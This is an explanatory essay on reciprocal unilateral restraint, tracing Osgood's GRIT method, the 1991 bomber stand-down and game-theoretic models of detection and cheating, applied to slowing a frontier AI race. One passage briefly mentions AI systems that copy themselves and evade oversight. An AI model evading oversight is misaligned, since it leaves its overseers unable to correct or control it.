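# Reciprocal Unilateral Restraint as a Route to Formal Limits on AI

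## What is reciprocal unilateral restraint, and why is it proposed for AI?

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American long-range bombers off alert, so they no longer stood ready to take off with nuclear weapons at short notice. He announced the step publicly and invited the Soviet Union to respond, but signed no agreement. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that Soviet bombers would come off alert too. In *Arms Control without Treaties?*, Bunn and Holloway (1998) count the exchange among the main examples of what they call "reciprocal unilateral measures".

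Reciprocal unilateral restraint means that each side holds back by its own decision, without a signed agreement, expecting the other to do the same. The sides are usually states, though in AI they can also be companies. Each side must actually give something up, such as by withdrawing a weapon or forgoing a test, rather than only make conciliatory statements. Neither is legally bound, and either can resume what it stopped if the other does not follow. The psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known version around 1960 under the name GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction), in which one side announces and takes limited steps, then larger ones if its rival matches them.

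Some specialists dislike the name. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) called "reciprocal unilateral" nonsense, since the Oxford English Dictionary defines a unilateral act as one without reciprocal obligation. It also warned that the word "unilateral" makes it easy for opponents to talk about unilateral disarmament. The political warning is fair. The logical complaint is weaker, because an act that creates no obligation to respond can still draw a voluntary response. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, uses "unilateral-reciprocal" instead, meaning that the United States would act on its own but also challenge the Soviet Union to take comparable steps.

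States can talk to each other without signing an agreement. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks came before every successful exchange of the 1960s in which one side made its restraint depend on the other's. Their definition is broader than the one above because it includes cuts that a state makes for its own budget reasons, with no informed expectation of anything specific in return. That stretches the idea a long way, since a state that expects nothing in return has no reason to change its policy if it gets nothing.

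### Treaties, political commitments and one-sided restraint

Bush saw restraint by separate decisions as one of several tools. In the address published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he spoke of steps "some on our own, some on their own, some together". The options differ mostly in how long they take and how durable they are.

A treaty is slow because two governments must agree on every definition and then persuade their legislatures. When Bush sent START, the treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, to the Senate, his message (reproduced by the American Presidency Project) called it a "nearly decade-long effort". Its successor, START II, went to the Russian parliament in June 1995 and was still waiting there when Bunn and Holloway wrote in February 1998. Bush could order the 1991 withdrawals himself, as commander-in-chief, without a vote in the legislature.

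A political commitment is a public promise between states that creates no legal duty. In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in a joint statement that by 30 May neither country would aim its strategic missiles at any other country. This differs from reciprocal unilateral restraint because officials negotiated the text and both presidents put their names to it. Bunn and Holloway concede that the 1994 statement could count as either, and they suspect that a written promise carries a greater sense of obligation.

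A state practising one-sided restraint does not ask for anything in return. In 1969, for example, the United States renounced biological weapons without making its decision depend on a Soviet one. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, classes both that decision and the 1991 exchange as "unilateral initiatives", which may or may not be meant to prompt a response.

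| Form | Speed | Legal force | How a rival checks | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed treaty | Usually years, including ratification | Binding | Agreed rules, often with inspections | Formal withdrawal or expiry |
| Political commitment | Faster, as no legislature has to approve it | None, though breaking a written promise has a political cost | Whatever the text provides, which may be little | At will |
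| Reciprocal unilateral restraint | Days or months | None | Its own satellites and sensors, plus whatever the other side chooses to show | At will, and expected if the rival does not follow |
| One-sided restraint | As fast as one government can act | None | The same means, but the restraint does not depend on the result | At will, whatever the rival does |

Reciprocal unilateral restraint is fast because there is no text to negotiate, but that also means nobody has settled what counts as a violation or who may inspect what. Each state has to rely on national technical means, the satellites, sensors and other tools it can use to watch a rival without the rival's consent. This works fairly well for nuclear tests, because explosions are hard to hide. It works badly for the warheads that Washington and Moscow promised to dismantle in 1991, and more than six years later the two governments still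 had no comprehensive agreement on how to count them. A state can help by making its restraint visible, for instance by removing warheads in plain view of the other's satellites.

A leader will try a step more readily if it can be undone, but Bidgood and Revill warn that the same flexibility risks sudden, destabilising reversals. They also see an advantage for unequal rivals, because each state can choose a step that suits its own forces, whereas a treaty would have to find a common measure for both.

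### The prisoner's dilemma

Restraint without a contract faces a problem from game theory called the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does. So both testify, and both spend longer in prison than if they had stayed silent.

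Two AI developers, or two governments, can be in the same position as the suspects. Both would rather slow down together than race together, because a race leaves less time to make the systems safe. But racing gives each of them the lead if the other slows down, and keeps it from falling behind if the other races. So both race, even though both would have preferred to slow down together. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes the leading American AI companies as facing this problem, since none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage.

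Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the same reasoning to governments and concludes that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. In the strict form of the dilemma, even certainty that a rival had stopped would not be enough, because that rival would be the easiest to overtake.

But real rivalries can differ from the puzzle in two ways. The sides usually face the choice repeatedly, so one that cheats today can lose the other's restraint tomorrow, provided the other notices. Winning may also be worth less than it looks. Wagman argues that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or speed up the building of their own successors. If leaders believed that, they would no longer see winning the race as the best outcome, but it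 is far from clear that they do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported the remark in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, alongside pleas from AI researchers for someone to impose restraint on the whole field.

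### Frontier AI, training compute and recursive self-improvement

Those researchers want restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer a medical question and carry out a long task on a computer. The frontier moves as models improve, so a limit based on today's best model will soon describe an ordinary one.

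Developers train these models on specialised chips, which process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust each model's internal numbers a little at a time until its output improves. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, and large amounts of it require data centres full of chips, so outsiders have something physical to look for.

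AI progress also depends on better methods, which get more out of the same chips. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI company's voluntary safety framework, gives an example in which a developer uses three times as much compute in a year and its methods become three times as efficient. The combined effect is that of a ninefold increase in compute. A cap on compute alone would stop the growth in compute but not the gains in efficiency.

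Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. A model helps to write code, run experiments and find better training methods, which makes the next model better and more able to help with the one after. Writers disagree about how far this must go to count as recursive self-improvement. Martin uses the term for systems that improve and replace themselves independently. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, holds that this has been the main driver of drastically faster progress since roughly the summer of 2026. Amodei's definition is more useful for designing limits because it treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, which leaves room to act before the process is complete.

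In its policy, Anthropic tries to mark a point on that scale. The company will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so the yearly gain in the example above would rise from ninefold to 81-fold (nine times nine). That gives some idea of how quickly a company that kept going could pull away from a rival that had stopped.

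### Why now

If negotiations over AI took as long as START's, the technology would be different by the time they ended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats a point from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI may advance past whatever diplomats are discussing before they finish. Even safety testing has trouble keeping up. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that laboratory studies of whether its models raise biological risks take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

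The first days of September 2026 illustrate how fast AI is advancing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. On the 6th it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". On the 8th it said that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

Arms control treaties are in decline in any case. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for at least another year, and in March the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich wrote in Bidgood and Revill's study that this arrangement still seemed to be holding to some extent. So in nuclear arms control, where treaties have the longest record, restraint without a treaty is already substituting for one, though shakily.

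The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) sets out a draft treaty with fifteen articles that would forbid the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The treaty also recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities that go ahead regardless, if other methods fail. Drafting such a treaty is easier than getting states to agree to it. Another proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", relies on threats instead of agreement. It is modelled on nuclear deterrence, and states would sabotage any rival's attempt at unilateral AI dominance. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects that as too dangerous a basis for peace and argues for mutual restraint and assurance.

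AI developers have repeatedly said that they will not slow down alone. In the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow unilaterally. Anthropic had by then dropped a pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The developers have an obvious commercial motive for saying this, and Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

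Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This objection to slowing down alone is much weaker if the others slow down too. The policy therefore includes some commitments that apply only when the company can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. By the autumn, Amodei was calling for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of frontier progress without a halt, and had committed Anthropic to one early step on its own.

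It is uncertain whether the nuclear method would work for AI, partly because different people are in charge. Bush commanded the bombers he took off alert, whereas private companies build frontier AI. A government that wants to offer restraint must therefore first secure it from competing firms, and Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between those firms are legally difficult without government support.

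Whether the approach is useful for AI depends on whether rivals could match each other's restraint before a treaty, early enough to matter, and on how each side would detect cheating that could take place inside the other's data centres.

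## How does Osgood's GRIT method work, and what did experiments find?

In a prisoner's dilemma, the side that holds back first loses out if the other does not follow. Osgood, a University of Illinois professor best known for his work on language and meaning, wanted to make going first safe enough for a government to try. He wrote about the Cold War in *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959) and developed GRIT at length in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He offered GRIT as a way to compete with the Soviet Union, and did not want the United States to disarm and hope for the best. He liked the name because the method takes determination and patience.

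### The problem Osgood saw

Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, argues that the arms race kept going partly because of primitive mental habits that he calls the "Neanderthal mentality". People find a consistent picture easier to process than a mixed one, so if we see ourselves as good and fair, we assume our opponents are bad and unfair. Sending troops to a friendly country on a rival's border then seems acceptable when we do it and outrageous when they do. Anxiety makes people fall back on their most familiar responses just when they need a new one. A distant danger such as nuclear war also motivates people less than an immediate reward such as an arms contract.

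When both sides think like this, each takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility and builds more of its own. Osgood told a Harvard audience in October 1961 that every Cold War move induced a military reaction and a "psychological mirror image", and that disarmament talks seemed futile in such an atmosphere. But he found some hope in how quickly each side copied the other, since they might copy friendly moves too. According to the student newspaper's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he pointed to a recent exchange over spy planes. The Soviet Union had returned the crew of an American RB-47, President Kennedy had repeated that U-2 flights over Soviet territory had ended, and each country's editorials had markedly changed how they portrayed the other. Kinder editorials are weak evidence that governments would give up weapons, but they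 do suggest that the hostile images could shift.

Osgood modeled GRIT on the arms race, except that each step is meant to lower tension. In what he called calculated escalation, one side takes a unilateral aggressive step, the other answers with a bigger one, and each hopes the other will lose its nerve first. GRIT keeps the unilateral first step, the pressure to respond and the gradual growth. Osgood called it "an arms race in reverse", a phrase that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) repeats in an article on his 1962 book.

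The diagnosis is open to dispute. Good evidence of peaceful intent should help if two states are hostile because they misread each other, but a state that is arming because it wants to dominate can read that evidence correctly and keep arming. Osgood did not claim that a government could tell in advance which kind of rival it faced. He answered the charge of recklessness by arguing that every course in the nuclear age is risky, including doing nothing, and that with GRIT the risk "comes in small packages".

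### The rules, step by step

Osgood revised his rules over the years. Bidgood (2021) notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* that Osgood's 1980 version had ten criteria and put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first if the other defects. Osgood's 1983 article also has ten. In the Harvard talk, he gave withdrawal from some foreign bases as an example of a first step. Following a base closure from start to finish shows how the rules fit together.

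The government first works out what it can safely give up. Under Osgood's rules it must keep enough nuclear weapons to inflict unacceptable damage after a nuclear attack, and enough conventional forces to answer a conventional attack in proportion. He saw the nuclear arsenal as both a deterrent and a source of security that let a country take limited risks. He also wanted rough parity in conventional forces wherever the two sides confronted each other, though both could have smaller forces. So the first base to close should be in a quiet region, and steps nearer the main confrontation should come later.

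Next the government declares a general policy of reducing tension and presents the base closure as part of it. Osgood insisted on a complete change of course, clearly signalled at the start, because he believed that threats and promises destroy each other's credibility. A government that closes a base and deploys new missiles in the same month will convince nobody. He therefore wanted the policy controlled as tightly as a war, so that no ministry or general could undermine it with a contradictory act.

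The government announces the closure in advance. Even a friendly surprise can be destabilising, and the announcement helps the rival interpret the act. The first step should also be small, because a sudden large withdrawal could look like a loss of nerve and invite aggression. The 1962 rules, as Clinton St. Quarterly quotes them, add that a rival should be unable to predict the kind, place or time of a step until the announcement. Osgood left that rule out in 1983.

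The announcement also invites the rival to reciprocate, without saying exactly how. Osgood reasoned that a precise request sounds like a demand and implies punishment for refusing. He also believed that reciprocating voluntarily softens an opponent's attitude more than anything else does. The rival might respond to the closed base by opening a consulate or cutting bomber production, and either would count. This approach is sensible if the aim is to improve relations, but it is less useful to a government that wants to limit one particular technology, because the rival can reciprocate generously in every field except that one. Such a government would have to be more specific than Osgood advised and accept that it may sound demanding.

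Under GRIT, a government carries out its announced step, such as closing a base, on the scheduled date, whatever the rival has said. Osgood wanted the step to prove the government's sincerity, and waiting for a promise would reduce it to an offer in a negotiation. He thought this was safe because the government had already decided, before announcing anything, that it could accept the consequences even if the rival did not reciprocate. The step should also be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible. Because hostile states are secretive, Osgood wanted early steps to have an obvious meaning, and he hoped they would gradually reduce resistance to closer checking.

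If the rival reciprocates in good faith, the government can take a larger step. If not, the government takes another step of about the same size, and continues for "a considerable period" even if the rival never reciprocates. Osgood compared this to the steady pounding on a nail. The steps should vary in kind and place, so that no single part of the country's defences becomes weak and the rival does not feel repeatedly pressured in the same area.

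Osgood admits that the persistence rule "raises the hackles of most military men", and their objection is reasonable. He does not say how long a considerable period is. He argues that the relative risk stays roughly constant when the steps do not grow, but this is true only of each step, and the total risk still increases. If a country has twenty similar bases and closes one at each step, it has lost a quarter of them after five unanswered steps. Varying the steps spreads the loss but does not remove it, so a government using GRIT needs to decide privately when it will stop.

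Under the 1983 rules, a government keeps going if its rival does nothing, and retains the forces for a proportionate response if the rival attacks. The rules don't cover a rival that takes advantage without attacking, for example by welcoming the base closure while quietly building another base of its own. The psychologists who turned GRIT into a laboratory procedure dealt with this by adding some retaliation when the other player took advantage.

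### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is the best-known simple strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. This works well between players with no shared history, but rivals in an arms race already have one. If two governments both raced last year and now follow the copying rule, each will race this year because the other did last year, and both will race again next year for the same reason.

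GRIT starts from that hostile position, with one government holding back this year even though its rival has just raced. If the rival is copying the other side's last move, it will hold back next year, and a single unrewarded step will have ended the deadlock. If the rival is an exploiter, a GRIT player may lose several rounds, whereas a tit-for-tat player loses one and then defends itself.

A government using GRIT also says what it is doing and why, whereas a tit-for-tat player can stay silent and leave the other side to work out the rule from the pattern of moves. Working out the rule is easy in a game with thirty quick rounds and much harder when a round takes a year and the moves are partly hidden. The moves in GRIT don't have to be equal or of the same kind. Osgood wrote that GRIT was "more like courtship than marriage", with each player watching the other and taking turns to lead. He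 shared the treaty negotiators' goal, and Clinton St. Quarterly reports his view that initiatives might supply the momentum that negotiations otherwise lacked.

### What happened in the laboratory

Starting in the 1970s, psychologists tested GRIT with prisoner's dilemma games played for points. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each participant faced an "other player" whose choices the experimenters had scripted. Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University ran most of these experiments with colleagues.

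In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play thirty rounds against one of four scripts. The GRIT script opened with a general statement of intent, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited. The second script competed and made deceptive announcements, the third played tit-for-tat without announcements, and the fourth cooperated half the time. Both groups and individuals cooperated most with GRIT. The result for groups is encouraging because governments decide in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals.

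GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds. By then all four scripts were cooperating every time without announcing it, so participants had less and less reason to treat them differently. This is therefore weak evidence against GRIT, but it suggests that conciliatory opening statements matter less as a record of behaviour builds up.

The comparison with tit-for-tat was not quite fair, because only the GRIT script included communication. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, tested each strategy with and without it. Eighty people, half of them women, played a game with six levels of choice, which Betz described to them as an arms race. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most. So communication helps, but it does not account for all of GRIT's advantage.

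Betz also found GRIT's clearest drawback, which was that participants took advantage of the GRIT player more often than of the tit-for-tat player. Communication reduced deception, but Betz thought the strategy might still need changing to prevent exploitation. Researchers later tried an obvious change, combining GRIT with tit-for-tat, in an experiment with 120 people, but the combination did no better than ordinary GRIT.

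The wording of the opening message also matters. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, had 48 people play ten rounds against someone who cooperated half the time. Some participants then received a handwritten note saying in effect "If you cooperate, I will". Others received one saying "I will cooperate" and explaining that this was how both could earn the most points, and the rest received nothing. Both notes produced more cooperation than no note, and the unconditional one produced the most. The gap was widest in the last ten rounds, when the other player always cooperated and was easiest to exploit. Most offers of restraint in AI so far are conditional, including the commitments that Anthropic will keep only if its competitors do the same. This evidence suggests that such offers are worth making, but that an unconditional first step should achieve more.

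Later experiments tested the parts of the GRIT message separately. The general statement of intent increased cooperation, but announcing each specific choice did not. The second result may hold only in the laboratory, where a player sees the other's choice within moments. A government may take months to notice a rival's restraint, or may never notice it, so a specific announcement gives it something to look for.

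*Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested whether GRIT still works when the side using it moves first and can be exploited. Ninety-six people chose before, after or at the same time as the scripted player. For the middle ten rounds, that player either used GRIT or kept cooperating half the time. GRIT produced more cooperation in all three orders, even when participants chose second and could safely exploit a player who had already cooperated. Here the advantage did last through the final ten rounds, when the scripted player no longer retaliated. This is probably the most useful of the experiments for governments, since a rival will usually see the first step before deciding how to respond.

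GRIT also worked on competitive people. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 participants into cooperators and competitors, then exposed them to ten rounds of GRIT, tit-for-tat, or complete cooperation with no explanation or retaliation. Both types responded cooperatively only to GRIT. The competitors also rated people in general as more competitive and untruthful than the cooperators did, a suspicion similar to what Osgood saw in Cold War governments.

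Retaliating before conciliation begins can help, although Osgood warned against mixing threats with promises. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (1976), Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner had sixty women threaten a scripted opponent with a ten-point penalty for not cooperating. When a participant imposed the penalty, the opponent took nothing, five, ten or twenty points in return. The opponent then began sending honest promises of cooperation. Women who had lost exactly what they had inflicted responded more cooperatively at first than those who had lost half or double. A rival may trust a conciliatory player more if it has already seen that player retaliate in proportion.

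One experiment bears directly on whether informal restraint can lead to a formal agreement. In 1988, sixty men played against scripted opponents and then negotiated, and the negotiations went better when the opponent had used GRIT. This fits Osgood's hope that initiatives would give talks momentum. But it is only one result, and the participants did not need a legislature's approval.

### From students to states

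These games differed greatly from a nuclear arms race. In several experiments, the scripted player began by cooperating half the time, which is much less hostile than decades of rivalry. The participants were playing for points and could not lose their country by misjudging the other player. They also learned at once what the other player had done, so they never had to wonder whether a promised step had happened.

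The choices were also cruder. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues point out that players in the conventional game can only cooperate or defect completely. GRIT depends on small steps that grow, so a game with only two options leaves out much of the method. Betz's six levels of choice were an improvement. Real rivals also often have unequal power. Drawing on research into bargaining and deterrence, Lawler (1992) argues that this inequality makes people use more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones.

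It is also unclear whether participants in the GRIT experiments cooperated because they trusted the other player or because they calculated that it would benefit them. The difference matters because a government that cares only about its advantage will respond to the calculation. The participants had to guess what sort of player they faced, which made the experiments more like international politics but made their reasons harder to identify. By contrast, *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) told participants that they were playing against robots that would stop cooperating for good after a single defection. Those participants knew what would follow from each choice, so the researchers could check whether they were playing in their own best interest.

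A more serious limitation, which making the participants' side more realistic would not fix, is that the GRIT player followed a script. Unlike a government, it could not panic, lose an election or face opposition from its generals. The experiments therefore show how people respond to patient conciliation, but not whether a government would be patient enough to carry it out. Osgood wrote that most real examples, such as the step-by-step pullback of American and Soviet tanks during the Berlin crisis, had been tentative and isolated. His one exception was Kennedy's series of initiatives in 1963.

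Defenders of the method reply that evidence from real states supports the laboratory findings. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between nations. In both the laboratory and international studies, a policy of general reciprocity usually won an adversary's cooperation when combined with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. This is the best answer to the objection that GRIT works only on students, since the international studies do not share the laboratory's weaknesses.

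Studies of historical disputes have their own weaknesses. For instance, Wheeler and Leng (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, classified the strategies used in twenty serious twentieth-century disputes as bullying, reciprocating, appeasing or trial-and-error. Such broad categories can help to compare reciprocating with bullying, but they cannot isolate the effect of announcing a step in advance or persisting when the other side doesn't reciprocate. Patchen's review supports the general approach of reciprocating and sometimes going first, but it does not establish that a government needs all ten of Osgood's rules.

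Neither kind of evidence settles an objection from the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, which Bidgood cites. Each successful round of GRIT leads to a larger step, which increases the temptation to cheat, and nothing in the method ensures that a rival that behaved well when little was at stake will do so when the stakes are high. In the experiments, by contrast, the thirtieth round was worth no more than the first. A rival that has matched several small steps may still refuse the next one, or cheat, if matching it could mean losing the lead.

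## When does it pay to match a rival's restraint rather than exploit it?

A rival considering cheating has to weigh what it can gain before the other side finds out against what it will lose afterwards. In game theory this is a short calculation, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly the other side detects the cheating.

### How much delay can restraint survive?

In each period of a prisoner's dilemma, a side gets T (temptation) if it races while the other holds back, R (reward) if both hold back, P (punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it holds back alone. T is the highest payoff, followed by R, P and S. Suppose they are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0.

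The two sides face the same choice in every period, and later payoffs count for less. With a discount factor d of 0.9, each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. The detection lag, L, is the number of periods before the other side finds cheating and can respond. Assume that restraint then ends for good and both sides race.

A side that never cheats averages R. A cheater gets T for the first L periods and P in every later one. Because of the discounting, the first L periods carry a share 1 − d^L of the total weight, which leaves d^L for everything afterwards. So matching the other side's restraint is at least as good as cheating if

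R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L

Collecting the d^L terms and dividing by T − P gives

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, restraint can survive a lag of up to six periods. A cheater averages 2.87 with six unpunished periods and 3.09 with seven, compared with 3 for holding back. If T rises to 9, the right-hand side becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and restraint can survive a lag of only two periods.

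A period can be any length, but the discount factor has to match it. With one-year periods and a 10% annual discount, six years of secret cheating would be tolerable, which sounds absurd for AI. Leaders who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, or who face an election, will discount the future far more steeply. At d = 0.7, the tolerable lag in the first example falls from six periods to one.

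Detection is usually a matter of luck rather than a fixed delay. Suppose the other side has a chance q of discovering cheating in each period. Cheating for one period gains T − R. Discovery costs the cheater R − P in every later period, which is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Cheating doesn't pay if q times that loss is at least as large as the gain, so

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

In the first example, a side that cheats gains 2 but loses 18 if it is caught, so a detection chance of about 11% per period is enough to deter cheating. If T is 9, the gain is 6 and the required chance is 33%.

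| | T = 5 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one period of cheating | 2 | 6 |
| Longest tolerable detection lag | 6 periods | 2 periods |
| Lowest adequate chance of detection per period | 11% | 33% |

With an 11% chance of detection each period, cheating lasts nine periods on average, compared with six under a fixed lag. For the same average delay, random detection deters better because the cheater might lose everything in the first period.

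The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this kind of reasoning famous in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which argued that reciprocity can sustain cooperation between self-interested players if they expect to keep meeting. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) draw the lesson that cooperation depends on how precisely each side can monitor the other and how much it values the future. But racing forever is also a stable outcome of the same game, so the formulas show when restraint can last but not whether anyone will start it.

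### What breaks the calculation

The most serious problem for AI is a lead that the other side cannot reverse. The formula assumes that a cheater's payoff drops to P once the other side responds. If a cheater with T = 5 could still get 2.5 per period after discovery, the tolerable lag would fall from six periods to two. If it could still get 3, even a lag of one period would be too long.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier AI that either side can break with a breakout, meaning a fast return to the restrained activity. A breakout succeeds permanently unless the other side discovers it in time to respond. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each side, a successful breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. A 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth no more on average than the pause. But at that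 level, a government that miscalculates and cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success.

The time available to respond also shrinks. Gan assumes a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower at first needs twelve months to overtake it, because the follower was mostly copying and soon has little left to copy. But both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years a secret programme could close the same gap in less than six months, and deterring it takes about twice as much monitoring as at the start. In the example, after about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either side. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the first day.

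Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the 19-month figure is not a forecast. The result also depends on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's scenario, a leader that waited out the full three-year pause while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first. A central question for any pause is therefore whether being overtaken for some months would be a disaster or only an embarrassment.

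Fear of catastrophe makes joint restraint more attractive, but it can also weaken deterrence by making the threat to resume racing less believable. When Gan sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than resume racing in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

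A known end date also undermines restraint. In the last period there is no future restraint to lose, so both sides race. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. AI may have such a last period if both sides expect the first to reach some level of capability to win everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even when each side can see exactly what the other is doing, a laggard that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. The paper's remedy is to combine verification with an arrangement for sharing the prize.

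Laboratory behaviour points the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps and a safe move 1. Each round offered a prize of 4, and the final prize was 100. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, so players could not plan for a known last round. As the title indicates, they still turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.

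A short pause can avoid some of these problems. If a follower needs twelve months to overtake the leader, the leader will still be ahead after a six-month pause, even if the follower cheats undetected the whole time.

False alarms make cheating harder to deter because they can end restraint even when nobody has cheated. Suppose a false alarm has a 5% chance of ending restraint for good in each period. Restraint then lasts twenty periods on average, so each side has less to lose by cheating. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 11% to 21% in the first example, and from 33% to 53% in the second. Forgiving the first alarm would help restraint last longer, but it would also give a real cheater more time.

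Whether cooperation recovers from a false alarm depends largely on whether both sides know the alarm happened. If one side wrongly believes the other has cheated and retaliates without explanation, the other sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a single private mistake of this kind can start a long or even permanent conflict, but that the two sides can eventually return to cooperation if both saw the mistaken signal. This is a strong argument for raising a suspicion with the rival before acting on it.

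Mutual restraint is harder to sustain with more players. If each of ten companies independently has a 95% chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60%. If one cheats, resuming the race in response also punishes the companies that complied. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model only two states, but they expect that adding more would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is rational.

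### Agreeing on a limit without negotiating it

The formulas assume that both sides know what counts as cheating. Without a signed text, each side has to infer this from the other's conduct. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, thought arms control might take the form of "a proposal embodied in unilateral action", which continues only while the other side matches it. He believed the superpowers were already doing this in small ways. For example, their patrolling bombers seemed to stay behind certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications.

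Schelling thought rivals could restrain themselves without trusting each other. Each side only had to see that it was better off if both held back, and to expect that if it resumed, the other would too. He even suspected that pretending to trust each other would make it harder for them to recognise their common interest.

He did think that tacit limits had to be simple. Two rivals can converge on "no nuclear weapons" in a limited war much more easily than on a maximum size or a list of permitted targets. Similarly, he expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than one in which each side chose which yields and altitudes to give up. This makes tacit limits harder to reach for AI, where many proposals are matters of degree, such as the pace of progress or a cap on training compute. Rivals are unlikely to arrive at the same number by watching each other, so at least one of them will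 have to announce it.

Schelling also warned that cheating matters more when both sides have few weapons. He thought Americans had reacted calmly to the first Soviet satellite because their existing arsenal was so large that no single achievement could upset the balance. A pause in AI may lack that protection if a few months' progress can change who is ahead.

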